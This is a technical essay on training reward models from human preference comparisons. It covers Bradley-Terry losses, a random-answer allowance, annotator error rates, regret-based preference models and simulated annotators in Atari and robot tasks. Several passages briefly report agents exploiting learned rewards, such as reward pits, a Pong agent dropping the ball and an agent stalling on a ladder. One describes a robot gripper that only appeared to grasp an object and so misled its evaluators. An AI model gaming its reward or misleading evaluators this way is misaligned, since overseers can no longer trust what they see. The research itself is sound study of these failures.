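Christiano and colleagues tested scores in an experiment they called "target". A program gave the true total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict these totals by minimising the mean squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though the totals contained all the information in the comparisons and more.

Christiano et al.'s explanation is that rewards on these tasks vary greatly in size, which makes the totals hard to predict. Take three clips with true totals of 1, 2 and 100. Predicting 90 for the last clip gives a squared error of 100, while predicting 1.5 for both of the others, which fails to distinguish them, gives only 0.5. Training therefore mainly corrects the prediction for the large total, although the difference between 1 and 2 may be what a beginner needs to learn. With comparisons, the push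 that one answer gives to a clip's sum never exceeds 1, however far apart the totals are, and it fades to almost nothing once the model ranks the pair correctly by a clear margin. Most of the remaining push comes from pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

The problem hardly arises in Atari, because the standard set-up clips the reward at each step to between −1 and 1. Events worth 10 and 200 points both count as 1. On these games the two targets performed quite differently, but neither was consistently better. The BeamRider result with totals rests on only two runs. Clipping would not have helped the robots, because if moving at speed 1 or 3 earned the same reward of 1, an agent would have no reason to speed up.

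A smaller change, such as rescaling the totals or predicting their logarithms, might have narrowed the gap on the robot tasks, but Christiano et al. do not report trying one. Their result is good evidence against fitting raw totals with squared error, but weaker evidence against using scores in general.

Comparisons also do not completely remove the scale problem. Deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of rewards, and a reward model trained on comparisons has no natural scale. Ibarz and colleagues therefore rescaled the model's output every 100,000 steps to a standard deviation of 0.05, a value they found by experiment. Still, one constant for the whole run is easier to manage than a scale that varies from clip to clip.

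### How much one answer contains

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the reward model already gives one answer a probability of 90%, the answer carries 0.47 bits on average, and at 99% it carries 0.08. These figures are upper limits on what the answer reveals about the reward, because an annotator who chooses at random gives an unpredictable answer that reveals almost nothing about it. The "tie" button in the 2017 experiments raises the maximum from one bit to about 1.6. A whole number from 1 to 100 could in principle carry 6.6 bits, though much of this would be noise if people scored clips as unreliably as the crowd workers scored distances.

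Ibarz and colleagues write that preferences provide "only a few hundred bits per hour per human". That is consistent with the pace of the 2017 contractors, who gave roughly 700 to 1,200 answers an hour, many of them predictable and therefore less informative. The 5,500 answers used to train an Atari agent contain about one kilobyte of information at most. Partly because preferences provide so little information, Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations of good play, which typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance.

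### What a choice reveals about size

If one clip is worth 10 and the other 11, the annotator picks the second. The label would be the same if the second were worth 100. The size of the difference can be inferred only from how often choices disagree when several people judge the same pair or one person judges many similar ones. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk define their unit of distance as the difference at which 75% of observers choose the better item. In their Gaussian model, 91% agreement means a distance of two units. At larger distances, the percentages are all close to 100, so a small error in the percentage produces a large error in the distance.

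When Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated experiments with known distances, the estimates came out too large because unanimous answers set no upper limit on the distance. Leaving out the unanimous pairs made the estimates too small. Their solution is to include in the estimation an expectation that distances are moderate. The penalty on large weights in the 2017 reward model probably has a similar effect. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk also advise against asking about obvious pairs. The distance between a very bad clip and a very good one is better estimated in small steps, through clips of intermediate quality on which people disagree, although the errors add up.

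Comparisons need some noise, though not much, to show how far apart two clips are. If an annotator never errs, the better clip wins every time, whether the difference is 1 or 90, so any set of totals with the same order fits the answers equally well. The same effect appears in the theorem by Shah and colleagues. As the noise in comparisons falls towards zero, wrong answers on the most unequal pair become ever rarer, κ approaches zero, and the upper limit on the error grows without bound.

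Even a perfect annotator reveals a little about the size of rewards if the answers depend on each clip's total reward. Suppose a clip with one large event beats a clip with three small ones but loses to a clip with four. The large event must then be worth between three and four small ones. The program that answered the questions in 2017 compared totals, which may help to explain how its error-free answers could train robots for which the relative size of rewards matters.

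People are less likely to add up events in this way. Ibarz and colleagues found that over short clips of Qbert, a reward model trained on human answers missed distinctions such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, while a model trained on synthetic answers captured them. Over 1,000 steps the difference mattered little, and both models tracked the game's score well.

Inferring the size of a reward gap from annotators' hesitation also assumes that hesitation depends on the difference between the two rewards rather than their ratio. If annotators found rewards of 100 and 110 as easy to tell apart as rewards of 10 and 11, the reward model would learn the same gap for both pairs, which would compress the differences between large rewards.

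### Graded answers and mixtures of formats

The annotator can also say how much better one option is. Developers of language models often collect grades such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three earlier ways of using these grades, all built on the Bradley-Terry loss. For its 2023 language model Llama 2, Meta tried subtracting a margin of 0 to 3 from the difference in rewards, so that a "significantly better" response needed a larger lead in reward. The developers of the HelpSteer2 dataset instead multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the grade. A third method turns the grade into a probability, for example 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest. In each case people chose the numbers by hand, without a model of how annotators pick a grade.

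Afsharrad and colleagues supply such a model, using a standard statistical method called ordinal regression. They divide the line of possible reward differences into one interval per grade and learn the boundaries, called thresholds, together with the reward model. The probability of a grade is the area of a logistic curve, centred on the reward difference, that falls into its interval. With thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, a difference of 1 gives these probabilities:

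| Much worse | Slightly worse | About equal | Slightly better | Much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

Unlike a plain choice, a single answer of "slightly better" now counts against a very large difference as well as a negative one. On held-out data, the predicted grade was within one level of the annotator's about 85% of the time, though this test is lenient because it counts neighbouring grades as correct. The method matched or outperformed the older ones on benchmarks for chat, reasoning and safety.

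Grades bring back part of the problem that comparisons avoid. The model uses one set of thresholds for everybody, so "slightly better" has to mean roughly the same to every annotator. The overall scale can also still grow without limit, because if the model places every training example in its correct interval, stretching all rewards and thresholds keeps improving the fit. Afsharrad's group need regularisation to stop this.

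Another option is to collect both ratings and comparisons. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality, whose position their model learns from the data. They point out that a comparison can take more effort than a rating because the annotator has to keep two items in mind, which matters more for long texts than for two-second clips. They tested the mixture in simulations with 100 items. In the most favourable case, a comparison took eight times as much effort as a rating, a few items were far better than the rest, and accuracy counted most for the best items. The program collected ratings first and then mostly compared items that had scored well. At the largest total effort tested, the weighted correlation with the true values was about 0.6 for either format alone and over 0.9 for a mixture,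 and any split between 10% and 90% worked about equally well.

That budget would have paid for 1,000 ratings of every item, which few projects could afford. In a simpler simulation with equal costs, random pairs and equal weight for all items, the mixture had no advantage, and comparisons alone did slightly better. The simulated ratings also shared one fixed baseline, so they did not drift as human ratings do. Fageot and colleagues note that most published studies favour comparisons. They know of only one that argues the opposite, a 2019 paper co-written by Nihar Shah, the lead author of the 2014 study.

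*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) uses a similar division of labour to pick the best few items from a large pool, such as job applicants or language models. Many random comparisons are wasted early on, because finding out which of two poor candidates is worse does not help to identify the best ones. Cheap thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings first sort the pool roughly, even though a thumbs-up means different things to different people, and comparisons then separate the leading candidates. An early version of the algorithm collected too many ratings because it treated information about the pool's average quality as useful. Comparisons cannot reveal that average, but it does not affect which candidates are best.

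## The assumption that one answer in ten is random

The Bradley-Terry model makes errors very unlikely when one clip is clearly better than the other. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people have a constant probability of making an error, however much the clips differ in reward, so they assumed that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time and applied the model only to the other 90%.

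The 2017 paper gives this assumption in words. Ibarz and colleagues wrote out the formula a year later. If P is the Bradley-Terry probability that the annotator prefers clip 1, the loss uses this probability instead:

$$Q = 0.9\,P + 0.05$$

The 0.05 is the probability that an annotator answers at random and picks clip 1. Annotators could also answer "tie" or "can't tell", but the formula treats a random answer as a coin toss between the two clips.

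In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues also gave a different reason for the term, to keep the reward model from overfitting to preferences that may be wrong. The 2017 reason was a claim about people that one could check by counting their mistakes, but a safeguard against overfitting might be worth having even if the true error rate were 4% or 15%.

### Ten per cent random, five per cent wrong

Suppose an annotator gives 100 answers about a pair in which one clip is far better. The annotator considers 90 of them and gets practically all of these right. The other 10 are random, so about 5 of them are wrong. A random-answer rate of 10% therefore means a flip rate of 5% on clear pairs, and a researcher who finds 5% wrong answers on such pairs would set the random-answer rate to 10%.

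This conversion does not work on close pairs, where a considered answer is almost as likely to be wrong as a random one. At a reward difference of 0.2, assuming that 10% of answers are random raises the expected share of wrong answers only from 45.0% to 45.5%. At a difference of 2 it rises from 11.9% to 15.7%, and at 10 from less than 0.01% to 5%. Errors counted over a whole dataset also include mistakes in considered answers, so doubling the error rate would overstate the rate of random answers.

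### What the term does to a single answer

The loss for one answer is now −ln Q, where Q is calculated with P as the probability of the clip that the annotator chose. Q lies between 0.05 and 0.95, so the loss for a single answer is at most −ln 0.05, or about 3.00. The lowest possible loss rises from zero to about 0.05, because no answer can have a probability above 95%.

The effect on training depends on the slope of the loss. In the plain model, an answer pulls the difference between the two sums towards the chosen clip with a strength of 1 − P. With the term, the strength is

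$$\frac{0.9\,P\,(1-P)}{0.9\,P+0.05} \;=\; (1-P)\times\frac{0.9\,P}{0.9\,P+0.05}$$

The first factor on the right is the pull an answer would have without the assumption of random answers. The second is the probability that the annotator considered the answer rather than choosing at random, calculated by Bayes' rule from the reward model's current predictions. The assumption therefore weights each answer's pull by the probability that the answer is genuine.

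Suppose the reward model puts clip 2 ahead by 5, but the annotator chooses clip 1. The probability P that a considered answer favors clip 1 is 0.0067. If one answer in ten is random, about 0.6% of all answers to such a question should be considered choices of clip 1, and 5% should be random choices of it. The chance that this answer was considered is therefore 0.6 out of 5.6, or about 11%. Allowing for random answers reduces the size of the loss gradient with respect to the reward difference from 0.99 to 0.11, and the loss from 5.01 to 2.88.

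| Lead of the clip that the annotator rejected | Loss, plain model | Loss, with the term | Pull, plain model | Pull, with the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 1.85 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 2.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |

In the plain model, an answer's pull on the reward model keeps growing as the answer becomes more surprising. With the random-answer term, the pull peaks at about 0.63, where P is near 0.19 and the rejected clip leads by about 1.5, and then fades, so moderately surprising answers change the reward model most. The term also cuts the loss from a mistaken answer at a reward difference of 10 from that of 14 pairs with even odds to that of four.

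The assumption has little effect on ordinary answers. In the Pong example, where the model gave the annotator's choice a probability of 0.38, the assumption lowers the loss from 0.97 to 0.94 and the size of its gradient with respect to the reward difference from 0.62 to 0.54.

### What happens to large differences without the term

Wrong answers add noise and also bias the plain model, and more data does not remove the bias. If 5% of the answers on a clear pair are wrong, the plain model fits them best when it predicts a 95% chance that the better clip is chosen, which happens at a difference in predicted reward of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. This best fit is the same whether the better clip is really ahead by 10 or by 100.

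With a random-answer rate of 10% and unlimited answers, the plain model would learn these differences for separate pairs:

| True difference | Answers for the better clip | Difference that the plain model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.8% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| 5 | 94.4% | 2.82 |
| 10 | 95.0% | 2.94 |

The plain model preserves small differences in reward almost exactly but compresses large ones. The largest difference here is ten times the smallest, but the model makes it only 3.3 times as large. Rescaling the rewards before they reach the policy does not fix this, because it multiplies all of them by the same number. An agent choosing between one large gain and several small ones could therefore choose wrongly.

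The plain model also cannot match all the answers at once when pairs share a clip. Suppose clip A is better than B by 5, and B is better than C by 5. To match the answers on A and B, the model needs a difference of 2.82. It needs the same difference between B and C, which would put A ahead of C by 5.64. But matching the direct answers on A and C requires a difference of 2.94. If all three pairs get equally many answers, the best fit puts A ahead of B, and B ahead of C, by about 2.25 each, which matches none of the three pairs exactly.

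If the model includes the term and uses the correct rate, the true differences fit all of these answers. But large differences are still hard to measure. True differences of 5 and 10 produce 94.4% and 95.0% right answers, and telling these percentages apart with reasonable confidence would take about 11,000 answers on each pair, twice the number used for a whole Atari run. Researchers still need clips of intermediate quality to measure a large difference. The term mainly keeps mistakes on obvious pairs from distorting the estimate.

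Label smoothing, a common technique that replaces the labels 1 and 0 with numbers such as 0.95 and 0.05, has nearly the opposite effect here, despite looking similar. With those numbers, it holds the difference in reward at 2.94 even if every annotator agrees.

### When the answer is right and the model is wrong

The weighting depends on the reward model's predictions, so it does not distinguish a rater's mistake from a correct answer that contradicts a bad prediction. If the model is confident and wrong, the weighting reduces the influence of the answers that would correct it.

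This could matter for the Pong agent with its endless rallies. Suppose a reward model trained on early clips predicts a total reward for a rally that is 5 higher than for a scored point. An annotator correctly chooses the scored point, but this answer has a pull of only 0.11. It takes about nine such answers to match the pull of one in the plain model. If the lead were 10, it would take more than 1,200. Ties are also weaker. At a lead of 5, a tie pulls the two sums together with a strength of 0.05, compared with 0.49 in the plain model.

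Enough correct answers still make the corrected reward the better fit overall. But that reward can be hard to reach, because training follows the slope of the loss, which is almost flat where the model is badly wrong. The plain loss is not flat there. Adding the term for random answers can therefore make the result depend on where training starts and the order in which the answers arrive.

The penalty on large weights reduces this risk by limiting how far apart the sums can grow. Answers on related pairs, where the model is less certain, also help because they can shift the same predictions. The results of Ibarz and colleagues are mildly reassuring too. Their reward model included the term, and they found lasting reward hacking only when new labels stopped arriving, so the term did not prevent annotators from correcting the model in those games. But they did not train a version without the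 term, which might have recovered faster. Neither paper reports how large the differences between the sums became, so readers cannot tell how often a correct answer was heavily discounted.

### Lapses in psychophysics

Psychophysicists measure how perception depends on a physical quantity, such as the contrast that a pattern needs before people can see it. Their observers also blink or lose concentration, and these errors, called lapses, have nothing to do with how strong the stimulus is. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, describe a general formula that allows for them:

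$$\psi(x) = \gamma + (1-\gamma-\lambda)\,F(x)$$

Here x is the strength of the stimulus and F is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The curve ψ starts at a floor of γ and levels off at 1 − λ, where λ is the lapse rate. If F is the logistic function, x is the difference in reward, and γ and λ are both 0.05, this is exactly the formula of Ibarz and colleagues. Statisticians use the same construction to protect logistic regression against mislabelled data, and call it robust logistic regression. Christiano and colleagues cite neither field for their assumption, so it is unclear whether they borrowed it or arrived at it independently.

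In the experiments that Wichmann and Hill discuss, the observer chooses between two alternatives. The floor γ is 0.5, because someone who sees nothing is right half the time. The lapse rate λ is a rate of wrong answers, so it corresponds to the flip rate. An observer who misses 10% of the stimuli and guesses on those trials has a lapse rate of 5%.

Wichmann and Hill show how much one lapse can distort a fitted curve. An observer completes 299 trials at six levels of stimulus strength and gets every trial at the highest level right. The fitted curve has a slope of 1.045 at its midpoint. On the 300th trial, again at the highest level, the observer blinks and guesses wrong. If the researcher assumes that lapses never happen, this one answer reduces the slope to 0.560, which makes the observer look far less sensitive to changes in the stimulus. If the lapse rate is free to vary, its fitted value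 is 0.014 and the slope is 1.062, almost the same as before.

The cause is the same as in reward learning. If the curve must rise to 100%, the fit can reduce the penalty for a mistake on an easy trial only by making the whole curve shallower, which corresponds to smaller reward differences. Wichmann and Hill concede that their example might look exaggerated, because the lapse occurred at a stimulus level much higher than the others. In general, they find that the bias depends heavily on which levels the experimenter tests, and that letting the fit adjust the lapse rate removes the bias with little loss of precision.

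They restrict the lapse rate to between 0 and 0.06, though, because, they argue, a higher rate usually means that something went wrong with the experiment. An observer who really lapses more often needs, in their words, "extra encouragement, or possibly replacement". The 5% that Christiano and colleagues assumed for their contractors falls just inside this range.

### One rate for every annotator and task

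The psychophysicists estimate the lapse rate from each observer's answers, whereas Christiano and colleagues set it by hand. Ordinary training data would probably give a poor estimate. The makers of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting psychometric curves, warn that data contain almost no information about the lapse rate if few trials were easy enough for performance to reach its ceiling. The 2017 method selected pairs on which its three predictors disagreed, so it probably showed annotators fewer obvious pairs than random selection would have.

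The researchers could have measured the flip rate separately by mixing 200 obvious pairs into a contractor's work. A flip rate of 5% would have produced about 10 mistakes, enough to estimate the rate to within about three percentage points. At 3 to 5 seconds per answer, the test would have taken 10 to 17 minutes. The researchers would have had to be sure which clip was better in each pair, but this is not hard when, for example, one clip shows a robot running and the other shows a robot lying on the floor.

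Christiano et al. assumed that 10% of answers were random, whether the labels came from contractors, from themselves when they taught Hopper to do backflips, or apparently from the synthetic annotator, which never made a mistake. Ibarz et al. kept the figure in 2018, when they observed mistakes in 5% to 10% of their human labels.

If the assumed rate is too low, the term removes only part of the bias. Suppose annotators give 10% wrong answers on clear pairs, twice the rate built into the formula. The plain model would learn a difference of 2.20 on these pairs, and the model with the term would learn 2.83, however large the true difference was.

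If the assumed rate is too high, the model instead overestimates differences, because it treats some genuine hesitation as random answering. For an annotator who hesitates as the Bradley-Terry model predicts but never answers at random, it estimates a true difference of 2 as 2.49. When the true difference is above 2.94, the annotator favours the better clip in more than 95% of answers, which is the most the formula allows. Only the weight penalty then limits the estimated difference. This is probably the less serious mistake, since a model without the random-answer assumption has the same problem with every unanimous pair.

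No published experiment from 2017 shows how much the term helped. Christiano and colleagues say that early experiments found it and their other changes to the basic method useful, and that their ablation studies analyse these changes. But none of the six variants in those studies leaves the term out, and with error-free labels, removing it would have shown little anyway. An informative experiment would vary the share of wrong labels and train with and without the term at each level.

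The constant error rate is a simplification. A contractor probably errs more often in Qbert, where short clips are confusing, than in Pong, and more often at the end of a long session than at the start. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) observes that most earlier work on detecting noise assumed errors were spread evenly, regardless of what the annotator sees. It defines alternatives in which errors depend on features of the behaviour or on how similar the two clips are. If mistakes cluster on one kind of clip, a single rate is too low for that kind and too high for the rest.

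### The term in current software

The open-source Python library imitation, which collects methods for learning from demonstrations and preferences, still includes the assumption as a setting called `noise_prob`. The source code of the relevant module, imitation's *Learning reward models using preference comparisons*, calculates the probability as

`noise_prob * 0.5 + (1 - noise_prob) * model_probability`

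With `noise_prob` at 0.1, the preference probability P becomes 0.9P + 0.05. The module uses the same `noise_prob` for every network it trains and for every annotator.

However, `noise_prob` defaults to zero in imitation. The library's documentation describes the default trainer as using the preference model and loss function of the 2017 paper, but with `noise_prob` at zero this is the plain Bradley-Terry model. The worked example in *Preference Comparisons* also keeps the default. Users can change the setting through the training script's options, but they have to know that it exists. An experiment run with the library's defaults and reported as the 2017 method therefore leaves out the assumption that some answers are random.

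Even with the term off, the library caps the difference between the two sums at 50 in either direction to avoid numerical overflow. This limits the loss from one wrong answer to about 50, compared with 3 under the 2017 assumption, so it hardly protects against wrong answers.

A `noise_prob` of zero suits the annotator that comes with the library. According to the documentation, only synthetic preferences are available so far. The program that generates them samples from the Bradley-Terry model by default, so its answers vary on close pairs but are almost always correct on clear ones. Setting `noise_prob` to 0.1 would make the reward model allow for mistakes that this program does not make. Anyone who replaces it with human annotators would need to raise the setting, ideally to twice their error rate on obvious pairs.

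## Labelling mistakes in nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues estimated how often their annotators were wrong and tested how much such mistakes hurt the agent's performance, which nobody had done in 2017. They kept the reward model of Christiano and colleagues, including the 25-step clips and the allowance for random answers. Before the agent saw any labels, however, they trained it to imitate an expert game tester, who had recorded three to nine episodes of each game. This let them add Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where random exploration rarely finds a reward, to six games from the 2017 paper.

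A full run used 6,800 labels. Of these, 500 covered the agent's behaviour after imitation, and the rest were collected at a falling rate over 50 million steps. In most runs, a program that had access to the game's score provided the labels. In other runs, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning provided either the full 6,800 labels or half as many. They labelled about 750 an hour, so a full run took them nine hours.

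In most games the agents did about as well with the contractors' labels as with the program's synthetic labels. They did better in BeamRider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. With either kind of label, a low score can mean that the reward model failed to fit the labels or that the agent failed to earn the learned reward. With human labels, it can also mean that the people made mistakes or wanted something other than a high score.

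### Mistakes made on purpose

To measure the effect of mistakes alone, Ibarz's group had the program keep judging play by the game's score but mislabel pairs at several fixed rates. The contractors had mislabelled 5% to 10% of their pairs, or 340 to 680 in a full run. At these rates, the program's mistakes did little harm in most games but serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Mistakes therefore explain part of the contractors' poor result in Montezuma's Revenge, but probably not much of their results in Pong and Breakout.

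The contractors' labels also arrived later than the program's, which weakens the comparison. The program labelled new clips every 100,000 steps, while the contractors labelled them about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps. The test with deliberate mistakes does not show how much this delay mattered.

The reward model's random-answer rate of 10% allows for 5% wrong answers on clear pairs, which is the bottom of the measured range of 5% to 10%. The paper does not explain how the researchers counted mistakes, so it is unclear whether this allowance was too low. If they counted only mistakes on clear pairs, it probably was. If they counted every answer that disagreed with the score, the measured range also includes hesitation and answers given by a different standard, and 5% might be about right for slips on clear pairs.

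### Why a few wrong labels matter when rewards are rare

In Montezuma's Revenge, most 1.7-second clips contain no points. The program labels a pair of such clips a tie, which trains the reward model to rate them equally. Only pairs that include a scoring clip can train it to favour behaviour that scores points.

If 2% of clips contain points, about 270 of the 6,800 pairs include at least one scoring clip, and these pairs are divided among different events, such as taking a key or opening a door. If an event appears in only three pairs and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two of the three labels are wrong is 2.8%. With twenty such events, the chance that most labels are wrong for at least one of them is 43%. This is very unlikely to happen for an event that appears in hundreds of pairs, such as a missed ball in Pong.

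Mistakes on ties could do even more damage, though Ibarz and colleagues don't say whether their program made any. If 5% of the ties in this example turned into choices, there would be about 325 false preferences, more than the 270 or so genuine ones. Many of the false preferences would cancel out, because they favour one clip or the other at random. But the true reward is zero almost everywhere in this game, so the agent can be attracted to even a small false reward that it can collect repeatedly.

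Enduro is the opposite case, because the car earns points continuously. The reward model failed to tell many similar clips apart, and its loss stayed above four times the lowest possible value. But it learned that crashes are bad, and the agent drove well.

### Annotators who wanted something else

In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, dying costs no points, but the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction. This was meant to help, but it created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating useless behaviour.

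The random-answer term cannot correct for preferences like these, because it assumes that random answers favour both options equally. If annotators choose a clip with a hit over a clip with a scored point 90% of the time, the term moves the learned reward even further from the game's score, because it counts some of the answers in favour of the point as random.

A higher random-answer rate makes this worse. If one pair in five is of this kind and the annotators follow the score on all the others, 18% of their answers are wrong by the score. Since random answers are wrong half the time, a researcher might double this figure and set the random-answer rate to 36%. But the model could then predict at most 82% agreement, so training it on pairs with 90% agreement would push up the difference in predicted reward until the weight penalty stopped it.

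Consistent errors can arise in a third way. In OpenAI's 2017 post, a robot gripper only appeared to grasp an object. The evaluators wanted the right thing and were paying attention, but the camera angle misled them. Such errors become more common during training because the agent learns to produce whatever the evaluators approve of, so a fixed error rate doesn't describe them, even if it was measured carefully at the start.

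### Judging the decisions in a clip

The summed-reward model itself may also be wrong about people. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge a clip by how good the agent's decisions are, and not by the rewards that happen to fall within it. They measure this with regret, here meaning how much a clip's actions reduce the best total reward the agent could still have achieved. If actions have certain outcomes, it is

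$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big(R + V(\text{end})\big)$$

where R is the sum of rewards in the clip and V is the best total that the agent can still earn from a given position.

In a simple example, a van loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination, five steps away. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. But the van can finish with a further −3 after the first clip and only with a further −7 after the second, so the clips' regrets are 0 and 4. If regret replaces the sums in the logistic formula, the model predicts that 98% of answers will favour the first clip. If the van also picks up a coin worth 1 in the second clip, that clip has the higher sum. Preferring the first clip is then a mistake according to the score, although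 the regret model still predicts this answer 95% of the time. Some of what researchers record as labelling noise may be of this kind.

Knox's group tested the idea on Mechanical Turk with a similar delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. They taught workers the rewards as amounts of money, had them play, and removed those who had not understood the task. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss on held-out answers was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. Regret describes the answers only slightly better. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to a typical probability of 57% for the answer a person gave, and 0.62 to 54%. The loss could not have fallen to zero because some of the answers were ties, but much of the variation in the answers remains unexplained.

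The regret model also worked better for learning. It led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model when training sets were small, and both models always did so when the sets were large. The researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to help the summed-reward model, which had done worse than random driving without it.

These results changed how some researchers simulate annotators. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates preferences between whole runs, because labels based on the summed rewards of short clips do not match human judgement. Regret and summed reward predict the same choice between two runs if both start in the same state and continue to the end, and actions have deterministic outcomes.

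If people judge decisions, it is surprising that the 2017 method works so well. Knox and several of the same colleagues offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). When a summed-reward model is trained on answers based on regret, it learns a number for each action that is zero for the best action and negative for all others. If the model learns these numbers exactly, an agent that maximises them still chooses the best actions, so treating them as rewards does no harm. When the model learned them only approximately, agents did poorly in several tasks.

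### Changing the annotator instead of the model

Another solution is to get people to answer in the way the algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this in the delivery game:

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the sum or regret of each clip | 39 to 43 | clear | clear |
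| Teaching people to work it out | 10 | clear | clear |
| Teaching it in one game, testing in another | 10 | clear | none |
| Changing only the question | 9 | small | not significant |

People's answers did not shift towards regret in the second game, partly because untrained people already leaned that way. Regret fitted their answers better than summed reward fitted the answers of people trained on summed reward. The researchers also suspect that calculating regret tired people out.

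They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to judge by summed reward. The contractors in 2017 received a similar instruction, to choose the clip in which better things happen. The question had only a small effect, which suggests that the instruction may have changed the contractors' answers only a little, but this evidence is weak because it comes from groups of nine people in a single game.

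### When the annotator is wrong about the world

Regret has its own weakness, because it assumes that annotators know the best play. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure on its right. A person who wrongly believes that the left edge of the grid connects to the right edge will prefer the robot to go left. If the reward is learned using the correct grid and the assumption that the person knows it too, only a large reward on the left can explain this choice.

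They propose to score a clip by its summed reward plus the annotator's estimate of the reward that will follow, and to learn the reward and the estimate separately. The false belief about the grid then ends up in the estimate, and the reward stays correct. In simulations, their method recovered the true reward from choices based on false beliefs. It probably would not have helped with the gripper, because the evaluators misjudged what was happening in the clip itself rather than what would follow.

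If annotators do take the future into account and the learner ignores this, the agent can get stuck just short of its goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) illustrate this with a three-state example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. In a version with concrete numbers, the agent waits 100 steps on average, loses 1 point passing through a stepping stone, collects a prize of 20 points and starts again. This earns 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. If the annotators like the stepping stone because it leads to the prize, the reward model might give it +1 instead of −1. Staying there then earns a learned reward of 1 per step, while repeatedly going for the prize earns only about 0.21, so the agent stays and loses 1 point of true reward per step.

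Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in the Atari experiments by Ibarz's group. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to the key. It can collect the reward for the goal only once but can stay on the top rung indefinitely, and the trained agent stopped there. Marklund and colleagues admit that their formal definition is probably too strict for real tasks, so the ladder illustrates the theorem rather than testing it.

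In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) also doubt that annotators know the best possible play. They assume that people have the easier task of adding up the rewards in the clip and then estimating how well the agent they are watching would do if it carried on in the same way. The estimate may be too high or too low by up to a fixed amount, so the model allows for consistent misjudgements as well as random ones. Their experiments compare training algorithms and do not test whether people judge clips this way.

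## Simulated annotators who make mistakes

In experiments with people, it is hard to vary one kind of mistake while holding the others fixed, and repeating the experiments dozens of times would be expensive. Synthetic annotators avoid both problems. Ibarz and colleagues used one to flip labels in Atari games. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) turned the approach into a standard test with five kinds of imperfect annotator and four robot tasks. In two of the tasks, a robot walks on two legs (Walker) or four (Quadruped). In the other two, a robot arm presses a button or sweeps a ball into a hole.

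### The B-Pref annotators

A perfect annotator adds up the true rewards in each clip and always picks the clip with the larger total. B-Pref describes less reliable annotators by adding two numbers, β and γ, to the Bradley-Terry model. If clip *i* has *H* steps and the true reward at step *t* is $r_{i,t}$, the annotator prefers clip 1 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(G_1-G_2)}}, \qquad G_i=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{\,H-t}\,r_{i,t}$$

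The rationality constant β controls how closely the choices follow the rewards. At β = 0 every answer is random, at β = 1 the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model (if γ is 1), and as β grows the annotator's error rate approaches zero. The noisy annotator in the benchmark has β = 1. How many mistakes it makes depends on the scale of the task's rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as raising β from 1 to 10. Lee and colleagues adjusted two other settings to the scale of the rewards, but not β.

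The discount γ makes an annotator short-sighted, so the end of the clip counts most. With the benchmark's value of 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight and the first step less than 1%. This annotator always gives the same answer for the same pair.

The other three departures are simpler:

- **Flips.** The annotator reverses its choice in 10% of answers, on obvious pairs as often as on close ones. This corresponds to a random-answer rate of 20%, twice what Christiano and colleagues assumed.
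- **Skipped questions.** The annotator discards a pair if neither clip reaches a minimum total, as a person might after seeing two robots lying on the floor.
- **Ties.** The annotator calls two clips equal if their totals differ by less than a threshold.

The thresholds for skips and ties are both a tenth of the current policy's average reward over the length of a clip. If Walker earns 600 points in an episode of 1,000 steps, it averages 30 points per 50-step clip, and both thresholds are 3. The thresholds rise as the robot improves, so the annotator becomes more demanding.

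### What each imperfection cost

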